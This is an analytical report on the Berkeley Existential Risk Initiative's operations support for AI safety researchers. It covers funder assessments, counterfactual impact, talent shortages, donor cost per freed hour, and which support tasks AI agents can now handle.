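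A shared service can spread these fixed costs over many groups. An audit takes much the same effort whether BERI serves 14 groups or 37, and a lone assistant who set up a charity to help one professor would have to do nearly all the same compliance work. The drawback is that the core staff divide their attention. In one two-week period Cooper logged 80 separate tasks, some of which would otherwise have interrupted a researcher. The tasks lasted from one minute to two and a half hours, and she estimated that half her time went on unplanned work, including new requests from collaborators.

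Cooper wrote that BERI had "numerous examples" of projects that would not have happened without it, but she named none. She was writing to attract applicants, so her claim adds little to what the collaborators said themselves.

### Judgments by funders and an outside reviewer

Funders can see more of BERI than the public can. One of its first funders was the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) explains why its manager gave BERI $14,838 the month after BERI was incorporated. Critch had asked for $50,000. The manager gave everything the fund then held, and other sources, including the EA Giving Group, provided the rest.

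The manager thought that a body outside the universities could give researchers faster and more flexible support, and trusted Critch to make it work. The manager also thought it would be possible to check after a year or two how helpful BERI had been. These are good reasons for a small bet on a new organisation, but they are predictions, since BERI had hardly started. The manager also admitted to not having checked much whether someone else would have paid, so the Long-Term Future Fund did little to establish what would have happened without its grant. BERI later asked its collaborators the same question about its own support. The fund had different managers by 2021, when it gave BERI a further $250,000.

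Open Philanthropy has supported BERI far more often. After the large 2017 grant and further support in January 2019, it recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, and later another $100,000 in general support. Its published accounts of the last two grants briefly describe BERI's work but do not assess what earlier grants had achieved. Open Philanthropy notes that BERI's staff reviewed the account of the $150,000 grant before publication.

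Repeated funding is still some evidence in BERI's favour. A funder that has made several grants knows whether BERI spent the money as agreed and kept proper accounts, and can ask the supported groups privately whether the help was useful. It may also have seen the confidential figures that BERI promised in 2017. If BERI had been useless or badly run, Open Philanthropy would probably have found out and stopped funding it.

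But a funder can renew a grant because the service is cheap and the recipients like it, without measuring what it did for their research. The two organisations' judgments are also not fully independent. Open Philanthropy funds CHAI directly too, so its support for BERI partly reflects its existing opinion that CHAI's work is valuable. If that opinion is wrong, paying for CHAI's engineers is also a mistake, however well BERI manages them.

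A general-support grant suggests that the funder has confidence in BERI itself, because it lets BERI decide how to use the money. A grant for a named project may mean only that the funder likes the project and trusts BERI to handle the payments. For example, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* (2022) records $40,000 for work with one AI safety professor. The grants for MATS, which came to almost $5.9 million, also reflect a judgment about the training programme more than about BERI. The two general-support grants, which best show confidence in BERI's own decisions, total $250,000, much less than its overall funding.

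Judgments of BERI from people who neither fund it nor receive its help are rare. The main ones come from a pseudonymous reviewer with a background in investment, who published yearly comparisons of AI safety charities on the EA Forum. After the 2018 comparison was published, BERI asked the reviewer to remove the section about it. The reviewer reluctantly agreed, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. By 2020 BERI was seeking public donations, and the reviewer called its work potentially "pretty attractive". In 2021 the reviewer gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and wrote that BERI would probably have been the second choice.

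The reviewer reasoned that university groups connect existential-risk research to mainstream academia but can be inefficient, and that BERI lets donors help with the inefficiency. The reviewer normally judged organisations by the papers they produced, which doesn't work for BERI because the papers belong to the groups it helps. BERI was also relaxed about getting credit, so many of those papers would not mention it. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on making highly advanced AI safe, similarly warns that its publication data need particular care when used to assess BERI's impact. The reviewer's favourable opinion therefore rested mainly on the reasoning behind the service and on trust in the groups that used it.

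The reviewer also had the impression that BERI would hardly ever refuse a request from a group it had accepted, unless the request was something like illegal. In 2017 BERI had described vetting every task for its impact. If the reviewer was right, by 2021 BERI exercised its judgment mostly in choosing collaborators and left them to decide which projects were worth doing. This is quicker, and researchers probably know more about their own projects than BERI does, but it gives BERI little protection against enabling a bad project once it has accepted a group. The reviewer therefore advised donors who were not keen on BERI's collaborators to give elsewhere.

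## Whether the helper or the donor could do more good another way

The leverage formula attributes everything the job achieves to the helper. This overstates the helper's impact if someone else would have taken the job and done it almost as well.

Suppose Ana and Ben both apply to assist a researcher. Over a year, Ana would add as much value as 100 hours of the researcher's own work, and Ben as much as 85. If Ana takes the job, she adds 15 hours more than Ben would have, and Ben is free to do something else worth 20 hours, so her decision adds 35 hours in total. She should take the job if her best alternative is worth less than that. If she could do research of her own worth 50 hours, she should leave the job to Ben, although she is better at it. Together they would then add 135 hours (85 + 50) instead of 120 (100 + 20). Economists would say that Ana's comparative advantage lies outside the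 job, because she is 30 hours ahead of Ben outside it and only 15 ahead in it.

If the researcher would otherwise have found nobody suitable, Ana adds the full 100 hours. A helper's impact therefore depends heavily on how hard the job is to fill.

### How assistants have weighed the choice

Matthew van der Merwe faced a similar decision before he became Toby Ord's research assistant in 2018. He had planned to join the first cohort of a research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and spend two years on his own projects. He expected *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, to have a large impact and thought he could increase that impact by about a tenth. A project of his own would have had to do a tenth as much good as the standard book on the subject to match that, and he thought it would take him much longer than two years to find and finish one.

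This reasoning leaves out the next-best assistant. If somebody else would have increased the book's impact by 8 percent, van der Merwe added 2 percent, plus whatever that person did instead. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Joe Carlsmith also worked for Ord at various times, so a strong substitute may well have existed. But the scholars programme could presumably have filled van der Merwe's place too, so his impact there would also have been smaller than it looked.

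Van der Merwe had not foreseen how much he would learn. He thought that working closely with Ord had put him a few years ahead as a researcher, compared with working independently. He had fewer chances to choose his own projects and publish papers, but he thought the learning substantially outweighed this. He also warned that such jobs "can sound a bit baffling" outside effective altruism, so the experience counts for less there. His next job was as research assistant to Nick Bostrom, so his own case does not show how outside employers would see the experience.

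Tanya Singh, who began as Bostrom's executive assistant and became the institute's director of strategy and operations, is more optimistic about changing employers. In 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, a career review that draws on twelve people who had held such jobs, she says operations skills transfer easily, so people can move when another problem becomes more urgent. Carrick Flynn flew from the United States at four days' notice to be the institute's office manager on a three-week contract. About two years later he was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He cautioned that he had a strong CV and that his path was probably not typical. The institute was also growing at the time, which made promotion easier.

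80,000 Hours nevertheless advises people who want to become researchers not to start in operations, because the move into research doesn't normally work. Van der Merwe's experience doesn't contradict this, since he was helping with research. Someone who hopes to follow him should check whether a "research assistant" job involves reading and writing about the subject or mostly managing the professor's calendar.

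Research management may suit would-be researchers better. Research managers help several projects to set goals, stay on schedule and get published. A researcher who had managed six groups on a training programme called MARS argued for short contracts in a May 2026 LessWrong post, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*. A manager might see how five groups work in three months, while a researcher joining projects one at a time would need more than a year. But the manager's own research stalls, and looking after other people can be emotionally tiring. The post is openly one-sided, and it recommends publishing a first-author paper before trying this.

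In *To PA or not to PA*, assistants who had worked for seven clients estimated that a good full-time match raises a client's productivity by 10 to 100 percent. A commenter who had an executive assistant estimated that the pair were worth 110 to 200 percent of the commenter alone. The commenter suspected that extra work often brings increasing returns, because the most widely read books have far more readers than slightly worse ones. This could apply to a book like Ord's, but it applies less clearly to a technical result, which is useful to other researchers even if few people read it. 80,000 Hours recommends executive assistance only "sometimes", to people especially well suited to it.

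Accounts of bad experiences are harder to find. An economics research assistant, commenting under *Readings and notes on how to do high-impact research*, wrote that everything depends on the supervisor, that bad supervisors are common in universities and that working for one can be "positively nightmarish". Applicants find it hard to tell in advance what a supervisor will be like. The commenter had a good supervisor but had seen many bad ones. The workload was often uneven, with late nights in some weeks and almost nothing to do in others, because researchers hire assistants partly to have someone on call. A poor assistant could also take up more of a supervisor's time than they saved, which the commenter thought made many academics nervous about hiring one.

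People who had a bad experience in such a job are less likely to write about it, because they may need a reference from the researcher, and in a small field readers could easily guess who that was. The published accounts therefore probably make these jobs look better than they usually are.

### The debate over whether good helpers are scarce

In March 2018 Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*. They based their case partly on a 2017 survey of leaders of organisations in the movement. When asked which skills their own organisation and the wider movement needed, the leaders chose operations 23 times, and management and general research 33 times each. They also estimated how much in donations a recent hire was worth over three years, allowing for the chance of hiring someone else. The median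 estimate was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one.

The survey did not separate operations from other jobs, so 80,000 Hours put the same question to a few managers, including Kyle Scott, who was hiring operations staff at BERI. Scott valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. The second figure is about half of what BERI spent from 2018 to 2020. 80,000 Hours calls the figures "highly approximate". They show that managers badly wanted operations staff, but they are not much use for putting a dollar value on a hire.

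Low pay explained part of the shortage at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told 80,000 Hours that a good project manager could earn more in business, while academic salaries were fixed. Someone willing to accept the lower salary could therefore make a large difference by being better than the person the university would otherwise hire. This argument is weaker for jobs at BERI, which sets its own pay and can therefore attract better candidates, making each of them easier to replace.

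The size of the shortage soon changed. *The career and the community* (2019) criticised the message that effective altruism was short of talent, because it had misled capable graduates who then could not find jobs and became disillusioned. In 2020, the website 80,000 Hours added a note to its operations article saying that recent hiring had gone well and that vacancies had become fewer and more competitive. Around the start of 2022, people hiring for these jobs disagreed about whether the shortage had returned. One recruiter for fully remote organisations regularly received more than 100 applications for an operations job and had never noticed a shortage. Others, mostly hiring in expensive cities, were struggling, and the recruiter conceded that demand was probably higher than it had seemed. Someone who spent two years preparing for a job because of the 2018 article could have entered the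 job market when employers least needed them.

By 2026 the reported shortage was mainly of experienced people. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described research managers as a substantial bottleneck. They need management experience and some knowledge of the research, and most people interested in AI safety would rather do research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which AI safety organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts.

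*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reports that vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. For work such as running a programme, they want someone who already understands AI safety, but mostly find committed junior candidates or experienced people with little interest in the mission. According to the review, much of the available information is old or unreliable.

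*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* reports similar findings from interviews with staff at a handful of organisations. There seemed to be plenty of motivated beginners but few experienced professionals. However, one small research organisation had just filled its operations job through a personal recommendation and saw no serious problem. Several interviewees thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, though a commenter doubted this. If the interviewees are right, employers could choose from many more substitutes than they now consider, and part of the shortage comes from how they hire.

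Most of the people reporting a shortage also have a reason to encourage applications, but the accounts agree well enough to suggest that an experienced manager will usually be harder to replace than a recent graduate who wants to be an assistant. The graduate may also add little as a junior researcher, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Applicants can get better evidence about their own case by asking the employer how they compare with the other candidates, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

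### What a donor pays for a freed hour

For a donor, the assistant job that BERI advertised at Princeton in 2026 would cost roughly $350 to $500 a week in wages, based on ten hours at $35 to $50 an hour. The cost of freeing an hour of a researcher's time depends on how much of that time each hour of the assistant's work saves.

The last column of the table compares this with paying for more researchers. It uses a guess that a research assistant costs about 60 percent as much as a senior researcher, which another commenter under *Readings and notes on how to do high-impact research* based on salaries at the charity evaluator GiveWell.

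| Researcher hours freed per hour of help | Hours freed per week | Wages per hour freed | Hours of a new senior researcher for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 | $350 to $500 | 6 |
| One third | 3.3 | $105 to $150 | 1.8 |
| One | 10 | $35 to $50 | 0.6 |

At a conversion rate of one tenth, the donor should fund the assistant rather than a new researcher only if an hour of the existing researcher's time is worth more than six of the new one's. At one third, the existing researcher needs to be a little under twice as good as the new one, which is easy to believe of someone who leads a laboratory. If each hour of help freed a full hour, the assistant would be the better choice even if the two researchers were equally good. The Princeton post is part-time, which makes it more likely to reach the conversion rate in the middle row.

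The true cost is higher than the table shows because of payroll taxes and the time BERI's staff spend on recruitment and administration. But the laboratory also wants help with publications and outreach, some of which might not happen without an assistant. A donor can't buy more of a professor's time, because the professor already has a full-time job. If the donor thinks one person's work is exceptionally important, paying for help may be the only way to get more of it.

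Donors are replaceable too. If another funder would have paid for the Princeton post, a new gift mostly frees that funder's money for something else. The post lasts only six months unless BERI raises more money, so a donor who paid for the following year would be more likely to make a difference than one who paid for a term already funded.

Someone who could do the job might instead earn money and pay another person to do it. *Operations in AI safety*, an account of a year in such work, mentions earning to donate and starting one's own project among the alternatives to applying. The Princeton post would cost $18,200 to $26,000 in wages for a full year, which a well-paid engineer could afford to give. Donating is the better plan if the money attracts an assistant who is about as good, but it fails if no suitable person applies. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens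 of billions of dollars on the risks of AI in the coming years. If they do, people who can run projects well will become more valuable relative to another $20,000. An engineer with no particular talent for support work should probably still donate.

### Which tasks AI agents can take over

When BERI listed roles for CHAI in 2017, every task on the list needed a person. 80,000 Hours describes how AI has advanced since 2023 from simple chatbots to agents capable of expert-level software engineering. A doctoral student whose two Python packages won't run together can now give the problem to an agent instead of waiting for a contractor. Four of the six roles consist mainly of computer work that agents can do.

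| BERI's 2017 role | What agents can now do | What still needs a person or an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | Prepare software for release, reproduce published results, turn algorithms into working programs | Choosing which results are worth reproducing and investigating surprising ones |
| Python developer | Resolve conflicts between packages, review code | Approving important changes |
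| LaTeX typesetter | Format papers and correct errors | A final reading |
| Illustrator | Draft and revise graphics | Checking that a figure represents the science correctly |
| Special projects | Compare design firms or desks and prepare an order | Authorising the payment and dealing with a bad supplier |
| Event coordinator | Find venues, manage registration, write to speakers | Signing the venue contract and solving problems on the day |

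Agents are most useful for tasks with a clear end and an agreed standard of quality. Employers face a similar choice with freelancers. An experienced grantmaker, commenting under *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work*, pointed out that a well-defined task often exposes deeper problems, such as confused priorities or tension between colleagues. A permanent employee can notice and address these more easily than a freelancer. An agent that can read all of a group's documents may notice more than a freelancer, but somebody still has to persuade the colleagues.

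Other parts of BERI's work require a legal entity. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty* gives examples such as hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors in other countries and buying from a supplier the university doesn't support. An agent can draft the employment contract, but it can't be the employer or act as a fiscal sponsor. A person or organisation also has to take responsibility if an agent with access to a professor's inbox sends a confidential draft to the wrong person.

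Cheap AI therefore reduces the value of many assistants. Suppose an assistant working ten hours a week used to free five hours of a researcher's time, and an AI agent can now free three of those hours for very little money. The assistant adds only the other two, so the conversion rate drops from 0.5 to 0.2 hours freed per hour worked. At the Princeton wages, the cost of each additional hour freed rises from between $70 and $100 to between $175 and $250. The assistant can avoid this loss by using the agent and spending the saved time on harder work, if the researcher has enough of it to delegate.

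AI agents can also make the remaining obstacles hold research back more. Suppose a project takes four weeks of research and two weeks of waiting for the university to approve a contract. If BERI removes the wait, the project takes four weeks instead of six, and the group can do 50% more projects in a year. If AI cuts the research to one week, removing the same wait shortens the project from three weeks to one, and the group can do three times as many. Researchers may also need BERI to use the agents at all, because agents require subscriptions and computing accounts that a university may be slow to approve.

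80,000 Hours expects that as people delegate more work to AI, there will be more need for experienced managers, who can check what AI systems produce and coordinate teams of people and agents. A researcher who directs several agents may get much more done in a freed hour than before. But if agents eventually do most of the research with little direction, human time will no longer limit progress, and a donor might do better to pay for computing.

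BERI's hiring suggests that AI agents have not yet removed the demand for its help. In 2026 Elizabeth Cooper wrote that BERI was expanding its team to meet increasing demand for operational support. The advertised deputy director's duties included accounting, cross-border compliance, fiscal sponsorship, legal coordination and personnel. Almost all of these involve responsibilities that an AI agent cannot legally hold. A recruitment notice is weak evidence of demand, but the list of duties fits the view that AI is reducing the need for people to do typesetting and routine programming much faster than it is reducing the need for an organisation like BERI.

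AI has also made it harder to choose helpers. The organisations interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* reported that they could no longer reliably judge from a written application whether a person could think clearly, because anyone can produce a good one with a language model. Personal recommendations then count for more, which favours people already in the field. A trial project of the kind BERI gave its contractors offers outsiders a fairer chance, as long as somebody assesses how they work as well as what they hand in.
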